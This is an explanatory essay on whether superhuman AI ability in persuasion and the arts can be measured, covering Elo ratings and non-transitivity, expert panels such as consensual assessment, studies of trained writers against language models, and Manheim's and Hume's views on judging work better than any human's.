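An Elo rating ranks all competitors on a single scale, which makes sense only if their results are roughly transitive. Suppose three speakers, Dora, Emil and Farah, debate one-on-one before an audience. Dora beats Emil 70% of the time, Emil beats Farah 70% of the time, and Farah beats Dora 70% of the time. If each pair debates 100 times, every speaker wins 100 debates out of 200. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each speaker in every debate, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for every pair.

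The ratings also depend on who debates whom. If Dora and Emil meet 300 times while the other pairs still meet 100 times each, the fitted ratings put Dora about 40 points above Farah and Farah about 40 points above Emil. The schedule alone produces this ranking, even though Farah usually beats Dora and Emil usually beats Farah.

Cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Imagine three equal groups of readers comparing three essays. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the readers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The groups might care most about different qualities, such as accuracy, style and brevity. When consistent readers compare fixed texts, the three majorities can't all be larger than two-thirds. They can be when speakers respond to each other, because one person's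 style may work especially well against another's.

In many games, cycles become less common among the strongest players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose, and recorded how each did against the others. They sorted the programs into layers of similar strength and used each layer's size to measure the cycling within it. The layers were small among the weakest and strongest programs and large in between, like the outline of a spinning top. Middling players can have many styles, each with weaknesses that another style exploits, but the best players have fewer such weaknesses.

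Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the spinning-top shape in every year of online chess it covers, with the most cycling at ratings of 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

If persuasion followed this pattern, ratings would be most reliable at the top, where claims of superhuman ability apply. But some contests don't follow it. In the game of Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the layers in Blotto kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to mix more and more strategies to stay unpredictable. A political campaign that divides its money among districts faces a similar problem, so cycles might persist even among the best campaigners.

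AI judges sometimes produce cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models to compare other models' answers. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were inconsistent on 4–8% of prompts, most often when the three models compared were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21–23%. These inconsistencies mostly averaged out over many prompts, and with careful controls the researchers found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's overall results for 20 models. But the sizes of the gaps between models did not add up, so the ranking depended on which model was the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other and then fitting Bradley-Terry ratings brought the ranking closer to Arena's.

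A single number can still predict well when the model behind it is false. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and chatbot votes, and rejected the Bradley-Terry model for all of them. Elo still predicted the next result about as well as more complex systems that allow for cycles, and often better. Complex systems have more numbers to estimate, and most players don't play enough games to estimate them accurately. With plenty of games per player, the complex systems can predict better, as they did slightly for the card game Hearthstone. On the chatbot votes, where each model had about 23,000 results, the two kinds of system did almost equally well. Cycles therefore seem to be a minor problem for Arena, at least on average. The researchers still caution against trusting an Elo order blindly, because uneven matchmaking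 can distort it even without cycles.

### How large a gap is

The size of an Elo gap depends on what counts as one contest. If one debater wins 60% of single rounds against another, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. If they instead play matches of several rounds, with the majority deciding the winner, the gap is larger, because luck tends to even out over several rounds and the better debater wins more than 60% of the matches.

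| Format | Better debater wins | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 60.0% | 70 |
| Best of 5 | 68.3% | 133 |
| Best of 21 | 82.6% | 270 |
| Best of 101 | 97.9% | 668 |

The figures hold if each round is independent. The gap is more than nine times as large in the last row as in the first, though neither debater has improved. A debater who won 62% of single rounds would lead by roughly 860 points in best-of-101 matches, about the same as the engine's lead over the grandmaster.

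Elo gaps can't show whether an AI is "more superhuman" at chess than at persuasion, because their size depends on what counts as one contest. Small advantages can add up over the dozens of moves in a chess game. Persuasion has no standard unit of play, so a researcher could count a message, a conversation or a whole campaign as one contest, and the choice could turn a modest lead into an enormous one or the reverse. Even within chess, changing the time limit altered Leela's rating at rook odds by about 600 points.

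A partial remedy is to compare the AI's lead over the best human with the best human's lead over an average professional, using the same format for both. A longer format would usually increase both leads, though their ratio would still change somewhat. The comparison also requires human entrants, which Arena doesn't have.

### What a rating can establish

A rating can rank competitors stably for a particular audience, set of prompts and format if there are enough votes, enough links between competitors and few cycles. That is sometimes enough to make a claim of superhuman ability true or false. Suppose an arena entered leading speechwriters under code names, and its visitors preferred an AI's speeches to those of the best human 90% of the time. The AI would lead that human by 382 points, and it would be superhuman at writing speeches that those visitors prefer.

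More votes would make the 382-point figure more precise, but they wouldn't show that the visitors' preference is what anyone else means by good speechwriting. A campaign manager might care whether the speech won votes in the election, and a historian might care whether it was honest. A different audience might choose a different winner, much as experts and ordinary readers can prefer different stories. The rating also has no maximum, so it can't show how close the AI's speeches are to the best anyone could write.

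To answer the campaign manager or the historian, the arena's organisers would have to either give a reason to trust these particular voters or measure something other than their preference.

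## Consensual assessment: ability as the agreement of experts

Psychologists who study creativity often ask several experts in a field to rate a batch of poems, stories or collages independently, without telling them what to look for, and then average the ratings to score each work. Teresa Amabile formalised this method in 1982 as the consensual assessment technique. In *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (2014), Baer and McKool defend it by pointing out that Nobel Prize committees also ask experts and don't award points from a checklist.

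### The procedure

Amabile defined a work as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field, judging independently, agree that it is. The definition includes no features of the work itself, so researchers can use it without a theory of what creativity consists of.

In a typical experiment, each participant gets cardboard, glue and coloured paper and has about 15 minutes to make a collage that conveys silliness. About ten artists or art teachers then rate the collages. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out the rules for the judges:

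- They all know this kind of work and have roughly equal experience of it.
- They work alone, with no training, criteria or discussion.
- They compare the works with one another, not with the great works of the field, beside which every amateur collage would score badly.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order, because a shared order could make judges appear to agree.
- If the task is new, they also rate technical quality and, where it applies, visual appeal, so that researchers can check whether "creative" just means "well made" or "I like it".

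Baer and McKool report that in one of Amabile's collage experiments, creativity ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings for novel use of materials, but only 0.13 with technical quality and −0.26 with neatness, so the judges were clearly not just rewarding tidy work. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Amabile wanted to learn how circumstances, such as expecting an evaluation, affect ordinary people's creativity. *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012) therefore recommends tasks that don't depend much on special skills. A test for a superhuman artist is meant to detect the differences in skill that Amabile tried to keep small.

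### How researchers calculate agreement

Suppose three judges rate five stories from 1 to 5.

| Story | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 |

The correlation is 0.6 between the first two judges, 0.4 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third, for an average of 0.4. Amabile originally used the Spearman-Brown formula to turn this average into a measure of reliability. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *r*:

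- Reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With three judges, reliability is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, just short of the usual minimum of 0.70. Adding a fourth judge who agreed with the others no better than they agree among themselves would raise it to 1.6/2.2, or 0.73, enough to pass. With ten such judges, it would be 0.87.

Reliability therefore measures how stable the panel's average is, not how closely any two judges agree. As long as the average correlation between judges is above zero, a researcher can reach a reliability of 0.70 by recruiting enough judges.

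The scores are also relative to the batch. Story D might average 4.67 among stories by students and 2 among stories by Chekhov. Baer and McKool accept that this rules out comparing scores from different batches, so an AI's score from one panel and a novelist's score from another can't show which writes better. The AI's work has to be in the same batch as the best human work. Even then, the best story gets top marks whether it is slightly or far better than the next, because judges have to use the whole scale.

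### Poets and students

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested whether experts are necessary. They collected 205 short science-fiction poems from college students, who each had about ten minutes to write. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6.

The poets' average rating was 3.1 and the students' was 4.5. This difference alone wouldn't matter, since a harsh panel and a generous one can still put the poems in the same order. But the correlation between the two panels' ratings was only 0.22, so one panel's ratings accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the other's.

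The students also agreed little with one another. Working the reliability formula backwards gives an average correlation of about 0.33 between two poets and 0.12 between two students. A panel of ten students would have a reliability of 0.58, compared with about 0.8 for the ten poets. All 106 students reached 0.94, but only because there were so many of them.

The students as a group therefore had a stable opinion that differed from the poets'. Random error explains little of the gap. The standard correction for it, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises 0.22 only to about 0.25. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the published student data include a highest average of 6.88 on a scale that ends at 6.

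How much expertise matters depends on the art form. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.71 between experts' and students' ratings of short stories. Experts also don't always agree with each other. The same paper describes a study of children's music in which three composers disagreed so much that the researcher couldn't use their ratings, although music teachers and theorists agreed with each other. In graphic design, *A CAT with Caveats* reports reliabilities of 0.56 for T-shirt designs and 0.69 for a typography task, both below the usual minimum.

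### Critics and defenders

Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, complain that researchers apply the technique in too many different ways. Some have used two judges and others more than a hundred. Researchers on one project seem to have asked each judge for 3,564 ratings, and it is unclear whether anyone can compare that many works with one another. Rating scales run from three points to ten. One study defined experts as people with at least three years of coursework, and another as people with eight years of professional practice. Many researchers also don't report whether they told judges to compare the works with each other or with the field as a whole.

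Even "agreement" can mean either consistent scoring or identical scores. If one judge always gives two points more than another, the two are perfectly consistent but disagree about how creative every work is. Cseh and Jeffries also warn that large panels can make consensus look stronger than it is, as happened with the 106 students. They want researchers to keep the technique, test these choices and settle on common standards.

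The technique's defenders had already answered some of these points. Baer and McKool note that reliability among experts usually falls between 0.70 and 0.90 across many tasks. They also argue that no better measure of creativity exists, because people would check any other against expert opinion. They concede that experts in another period may reach a different verdict, but think this hardly matters for students' everyday work. It matters much more for an artist who might change the field.

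The method's defenders disagree about what agreement among judges proves. Hennessey and colleagues hold that a work is highly creative by definition if suitable judges independently agree that it is. Kaufman and colleagues reply that experts could agree and still use the wrong standards or share a bias. Kaufman's group seems to be right, because the 106 students' ratings were also highly reliable, yet the defenders don't accept them as a measure of good poetry. So the argument for relying on the poets' ratings has to rest on what the poets know rather than on their agreement.

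Some of that knowledge is easy to pass on. In an experiment that Kaufman and Baer describe, five judges who were trained in psychology but weren't artists looked at drawings alongside experts' ratings of them. When the judges rated 20 new drawings, their scores correlated at about 0.9 with artists' scores. So people can quickly learn the experts' standard for simple drawings, but they could do this whether the standard was correct or merely customary.

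### Trained writers against language models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared 28 trained writers with three AI models. Nearly all the writers had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing, from a leading American programme. Their task was to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Sally Rooney.

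Three writers imitated each author. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another real passage, then wrote a new version of that passage in 200 to 450 words, for $75 and with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and this gave 150 pairs of human and AI texts. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which gave another 90 pairs.

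The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated readers from Britain and the United States. Three experts and five lay readers compared each pair without knowing who or what had written either text. The table shows how often the majority preferred the human text.

| Opponent | Experts, quality | Lay readers, quality | Experts, closeness to author's style | Lay readers, closeness to author's style |
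|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 82.7% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

On quality, the experts preferred the human writers to the prompted models by the equivalent of about 272 Elo points, but they preferred the fine-tuned model to the writers by about 85. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 90 pairs. The 95% range for the fine-tuned model's share of wins is roughly 52% to 72%, which corresponds to a lead of 15 to 165 points.

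Majority voting also widens the gaps, for the same reason that a longer debate format does. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analysed individual choices in a companion study with 28 expert readers and 516 lay readers. A single expert had a 58% probability of preferring the fine-tuned AI's writing for quality, a gap of 56 Elo points. For a single lay reader, the probability was 70%, a gap of 147 Elo points.

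Lay readers tended to prefer the AI's writing for quality even before fine-tuning. In the smaller experiment, their 56% preference for the prompted models was too close to 50% to be conclusive, but the 516 readers in the companion study clearly preferred the AI. They had no clear preference on style.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the imagery and whether a passage explained too much. The experts agreed with each other fairly well on quality (kappa was 0.41 for the prompted texts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones), while lay readers barely agreed. The higher figure suggests that the fine-tuned model clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others,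 rather than being hard to tell apart from the writers.

### What short imitations leave untested

The fine-tuned model beat early-career writers, but it wasn't compared with the 50 authors. The researchers left out those authors' own passages because judges might have read them before or found them online. The early-career writers were still strong, and several had won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers. But a claim about the best human novelists requires a comparison with those novelists.

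A few hundred words can show a writer's voice and control of sentences but, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge, may not show plot, character development or structure. Both sides also worked from summaries of the passage, so neither had to invent a story. An imitator also has a target to match, whereas an original artist, like Simon's architect, decides much of what the work should achieve. A perfect imitation of Woolf would show that the imitator could write in her style, but not that the imitator could have developed that style without her.

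The two sides also had different resources. The writers had 20 sample passages and whatever they had read before, while fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts contained. Even so, the median cost of training the model on an author and generating 100,000 words was $81, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged for that length. This difference reflects the effort needed to produce the text rather than the models' ability. The three models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

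### Why other comparisons conflict

Earlier comparisons of human and AI writing reached opposite conclusions, and *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) examines whether differences among readers explain why. In one study it cites, ordinary readers preferred AI poems even to Shakespeare's. In another, six literary experts preferred film synopses by the Spanish writer Patricio Pron to GPT-4's. In a third, literary experts found that stories from *The New Yorker* met far more criteria for creativity than AI stories written from the same plots.

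Marco and colleagues reanalysed five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and synopses and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and changes of mood, and trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

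These readers resemble the two critics who accept every score for the AI novelist but weight originality differently. However, each set of ratings came from one kind of reader, so experts and non-experts were mostly judging different texts on different forms, which could account for part of the gap. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) also reports that readers' judgments of very short Spanish stories varied significantly with their expertise and reading habits.

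### Telling judges who made the work

Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the authorship of every text because earlier research had found that people's judgements of AI writing are biased. Hennessey and colleagues describe an older experiment in which students rated collages by children and adults. One group saw the makers' true ages, a second saw the ages reversed, and a third saw no ages. Both groups that saw ages, true or false, gave higher ratings than the group that saw none. So a test of the label "made by AI" also needs works labelled as human and works with no label. Otherwise, researchers can't separate the effect of learning that a machine made something from the effect of learning anything about its maker.

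Hiding the label may not be enough if judges can recognise AI prose. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts were much less likely to choose prompted texts with high detection scores. The experts may have disliked the clichés in these texts, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote the texts and marked them down for that. Clichés and similar features of style explained about 16% of the effect. Lay readers didn't mark down texts that the detector flagged.

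A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers. They showed each writer pairs in which a judge had preferred an AI text to the writer's own, and pairs in which the writer had preferred an AI text to another person's. Several were distressed. One worried about having rewarded readability over something newer, and others now saw the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. The interviews don't measure how much a label changes ratings, because the writers saw only pairs that the AI had won and didn't score them again.

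Readers who change their judgment of a text after learning who wrote it aren't necessarily biased. One writer said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". For readers who expect this, human authorship is one of the criteria for good literature, and a blind test leaves it out. An AI could write better sentences than any human and still not dominate human novelists by their standard. Readers who care only about the words on the page, however, should ignore who wrote them.

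### Whether "superhuman artist" has one answer

Experts judged the prompted models worse than the trained writers, but lay readers judged them slightly better. Adding more judges wouldn't settle this disagreement, which disappears only if one group has the authority to decide.

Kaufman and Baer think experts' opinions should override everyone else's when the two conflict. This is persuasive for nuclear engineering, where a bad design fails whatever the public thinks, but less so for fiction, because many novelists are partly trying to affect ordinary readers. Kaufman and colleagues themselves say that the best judges depend on the purpose, and that a film studio predicting ticket sales may do better to ask novices.

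Experts' ratings can also vary by profession. When artists, art teachers and psychologists rated the same children's collages, the artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' but only 0.44 with the psychologists'. Whoever appoints the panel therefore influences the result, even if every member is qualified.

Sometimes the choice of panel makes no difference. Experts and lay readers both preferred the fine-tuned model, so by either group's judgment it was better than these writers at short imitations. Likewise, an AI would count as a superhuman artist if every reasonable panel ranked its original work above that of the best living artists. But Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges with at least as much expertise as the people who made the work, and no human panel could meet that condition for an artist better than all humans.

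## Whether judges can recognise work better than any human's

Judges may still see that a work is better than others even if they could not have made it. If they can't, human ratings will stop registering improvement somewhere near the level of the best humans, and a superhuman artist will look merely good, or even bad. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, expects this to happen in many fields as AI improves.

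### Manheim's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. In many fields, people measure an AI system by comparing its answers with those of human experts.
2. Once the system is better than the experts, some of their disagreements are the experts' mistakes, but the comparison counts them as the system's.
3. Competition avoids this problem, because games between systems show which is stronger without anyone grading the play.
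4. Many fields have no competition and no other objective check.

In those fields, Manheim concludes, people probably won't know when AI becomes far better than the best humans.

His main illustration is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have assessed Mac Hack VI, an early program, by grading its moves. This method would have ranked chess programs well until the late 1990s, when it would have started to fail because the moves grandmasters liked did not always win. Ten years later, their grades would have been meaningless. Even a grandmaster who played a program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly stronger. Games between engines show that programs were not wildly better than the best humans for about a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

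Medicine has no equivalent of winning a game. Manheim asks what would happen if an AI system could detect a cancer that no doctor could see on the scan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, doctors can see it in 80 of them, and the doctors' labels are used as the answer key. The table compares a system that copies the doctors with one that finds every cancer and raises no false alarms.

| System | Correct by the doctors' labels | Correct by what patients later develop |
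|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Finds every cancer | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The better system gets the lower score until the other 20 patients develop cancers that doctors can diagnose. Even then, someone has to go back and compare the records, which Manheim thinks unlikely. Treatment is a harder case, because if a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, so no patient's recovery can show that they were wrong. A clinical trial could settle the question, but someone would first have to think the drug worth testing.

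Manheim recognises that people can also identify superhuman performance without competition. Mathematicians can check a proof that none of them could have found, and accident records can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But these checks may not show how much better the system is. Because the cars keep to the speed limit, for example, nobody learns whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds.

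### When a weaker judge is good enough

The second step of the argument seems to imply that judges can't rank performers better than themselves. Chess provides a counterexample. In 2006, Guid and Bratko used a program called Crafty to compare fourteen world champions by how far, on average, their moves fell short of the moves the program preferred. Crafty was weaker than at least some of the champions. ChessBase's *Computers choose* defends the method by arguing that the program's small occasional errors should cancel out over the more than 37,000 positions it evaluated.

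If a judge's errors are independent and have a typical size of *s*, the typical error in an average over *n* positions is:

- Error of the average = *s* / √*n*

Each champion had about 2,600 positions on average, which would shrink the error to roughly a fiftieth of its original size.

However, averaging removes only random errors. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* calls Crafty's apparent ability to rank champions counterintuitive and says it needs justification, because the ranking changed with how far ahead the program searched. It also warns that this kind of measure tends to favour quiet players over tacticians who deliberately steer games into difficult positions. A program with that bias would repeat it in every game, so evaluating more positions would not remove it.

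If a thousand critics each misjudge a novel in their own way, their average judgment may still be right, even though none of them could have written the book. But adding critics won't help if they all dislike the feature that makes the novel better. Judges can therefore be weaker than the performers as long as their errors are unrelated to what makes the best work better. That condition is hardest to trust for superhuman work, which may differ from familiar work in ways that every human judge misreads.

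### Recognising what one could not make

People are often better at judging than at making. For example, Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that people are much better at recognising a word they have seen than at recalling it. He thinks most human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it in their judgements but can't consult it directly.

Every possible short story can be pictured as a point on a line, with a curve above the line showing how good each story is. A reader shown one story can sense the curve's height there, but can't say where the curve is highest. A computer that has learned the curve from many readers' verdicts can search for its peak. It could then produce a story better than any human's, and readers would recognise it as better.

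Some evidence comes from text summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the comparison may be unfair because the raters had explicit guidelines and the human writers may not have been trying to meet them.

A machine that works this way learns to produce what readers rate highest, even where the readers are wrong. If they mistake confident summaries for accurate ones, it will learn to write confident summaries. For some tasks, though, human opinion determines the right answer. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which depends on what people take it to mean. A machine can beat individuals at such a task by being more consistent or by matching experts, but it can't discover that everyone has misunderstood the language.

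People can also catch mistakes in work that they can't grade. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that contradicted each other. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. These checks can expose a bad judge but can't show that a judge is superhuman, since a machine can be consistent and still wrong. They would also help little with poetry, which has few logical rules to break.

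### Late recognition and Hume's true judges

The history of art gives Manheim some support. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it appeared in 1851, and critics began to treat it as a masterpiece only in the 1920s, some thirty years after his death. Perhaps the first readers missed its qualities, or perhaps tastes changed. Either way, human readers eventually admired it. If there are great books that nobody will ever appreciate, they can't appear on any list of neglected masterpieces.

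The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), trusted a work's lasting reputation more than its early one. He argued that fashion and envy distort people's judgment of a new work but fade with time. Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome, still had admirers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", the few people he thought combined good sense, delicate feeling, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice.

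Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other detects a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince.

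Parts of Hume's essay suggest that judges would struggle with superhuman work. He says people acquire skill in judging work the same way they acquire skill in making it, through practice, so the two skills may have similar limits. He also says people naturally take the best work they know for perfection. But he thought many people who can't perceive a beauty unaided will enjoy it once someone points it out. Critics might therefore learn to appreciate a superhuman novelist by reading the novels, just as Go players have studied the strange moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional in 2016. However, the Go players knew which moves deserved study because AlphaGo had won, and readers would have no such reason to persist with one baffling novel rather than another.

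According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, the usual objection to Hume's essay is that it is circular, because it identifies the best works as those that true judges endorse and true judges as those who endorse the best works. Hume answered that whether someone has good sense or lacks prejudice is a question of fact. Peter Kivy and later critics reply that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still decide whether a judge's feelings are delicate enough or whether the judge has made the right comparisons.

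Hume's story of the key suggests a partial solution. An experimenter could plant small flaws in some copies of a passage and see which readers notice them, without asking what anyone likes. This would identify perceptive readers, but it would not settle how much each quality should count, which is where standards are most contested. Hume accepted that some differences in taste are blameless, such as a reader preferring Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

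Hume was also a fallible judge. He thought that ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic and far fewer people read Addison. The test of time may have shown that he was wrong, but nobody assessing a new AI system can wait that long.

### Taste that nobody has written down

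Judges may agree about quality without being able to explain what they are agreeing on. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's shared taste can be written down as criteria. They collected 317 million preference judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements came from decisions people had already made in ordinary life, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or upvoting a joke.

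For each of 42 tasks, the researchers built three models to predict which texts people had preferred. One used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. Another added an AI judge's scores on criteria stated in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. The full model also learned directly from the texts and the verdicts, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had described.

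A model's score is the chance that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer, so guessing scores 0.5. The share of predictable taste that the criteria capture is:

- Stated share = (score with criteria − 0.5) / (score of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore account for 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's score above 0.5. The remaining 43% is what the full model learned beyond the criteria.

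The largest gaps were in fiction and academic peer review, where Spangher and colleagues put the unstated part at 34–39%. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria captured at least 85% overall, although they missed more than a quarter on some coding and mathematics tasks. Humour was easier to describe than the team expected, and criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the predictable taste in joke upvotes. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in the decision. In fiction, experts' best-of lists showed no gap, so the experts' taste was easier to put into words than the crowd's.

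These are estimates of what machines could put into words. A language model proposed many of the criteria, and no expert in any of the fields wrote a list for the experiment. The human decisions are also imperfect signs of taste, since people may cite a paper because it is famous.

Choosing texts by stated criteria tends to miss what those criteria leave out. Spangher and colleagues used the criteria model and the full model to rank the same pools of AI-written and human texts. The full model's top-ranked text stood, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, but the criteria model's top text reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top text was a scene full of dialogue and escalating tension, while the full model's was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue.

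The team did not ask people to rate these texts or train an AI system on either ranking, so this experiment only suggests what such training would do. Texts that people had already judged provide firmer evidence. When the two models picked different stories, the full model chose the one readers had upvoted 1.5 times as often as the criteria model did. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1. A developer who rewards an AI writer for meeting a list of criteria may therefore get stories that meet the criteria but please readers less.

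Spangher and colleagues also suggest that AI may never surpass humans at tasks such as creative writing, where taste is shared and largely unstated. Their results offer little support for this, because a fairly small language model learned the unstated part of taste, as they measure it, from people's verdicts. The search that Cunningham describes could use that knowledge without anyone putting it into words. The fine-tuned model that beat trained writers at short imitations had also learned from examples rather than from a list of rules.

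They have a better argument, which they call speculative. Some communication works because it shows that two people share an understanding, and groups keep changing their conventions in ways that no fixed rule can capture. Their example, from the sociologists Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, is a genuine love letter. A machine may be unable to write one, however good its sentences, because a genuine love letter depends on who writes it. Changing conventions are a smaller obstacle, since developers can keep training a model on new verdicts.

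If a group's shared taste is the standard, a machine can't be more accurate than the whole group about what the group likes. But it may predict the group's verdict better than any one member can, and it may write stories that the group prefers to anything its members have written.

### Experts who cannot pick the winner

Experts can misjudge persuasion even though an experiment can check their judgement. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked.

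Both the professionals and the public did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reports that messages differ widely in their effects, but experts can't predict the differences. So the predictions didn't fail simply because all the messages worked about equally well. The experts also disagreed with each other, so a small panel of them would probably fail the agreement test used in creativity research. Many campaigns now run experiments instead. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of them, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more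 than 500,000 people.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* suggests that experts do sometimes have an advantage. In that study, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioural-science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. This is weaker evidence than the test with 172, because it covers only seven messages on a single health topic.

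Manheim expects human judgement to break down when machines approach the level of the best humans. The political professionals were assessing ordinary messages, so in persuasion human judgement seems to break down much earlier.

### "No one can tell" and "there is nothing to tell"

The professionals couldn't tell which message was most persuasive, but the experiment showed which one was. In art, it is less clear that there is always such a fact to discover. Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, imagines a superintelligence composing music that sounds like static to people, who can't tell "whether it's genius or gibberish". A commenter, Gwern, replied that people could test the static for hidden structure by seeing whether other algorithms could predict or compress it. Finding structure would rule out pure noise, but it wouldn't show that the music was great.

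Hume thought the rules of art were generalisations about what had pleased people in all countries and ages. On one reading of him, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes but doubts, to call a work beautiful is to say that it would please anyone who perceived it under ideal conditions. A novel could then be better than any critic has yet noticed, just as a vase can be brittle even if nobody ever breaks it. On this view, a machine's novel is already better than every human one if patient and unprejudiced readers would come to prefer it, even though no one can tell yet.

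The same view rules out greatness that no human could ever respond to. If no possible listener would respond to the static, it has no greatness for judges to recognise, at least as music for people. Someone who thinks that beauty exists independently of human responses will disagree, but would have to explain what else makes the static good. Judges also have no superiority to recognise in a case like that of the two novelists, whose ranking depended on the weight given to originality. A superhuman artist is therefore possible on this view, but only if people could in principle come to feel the artist's superiority.

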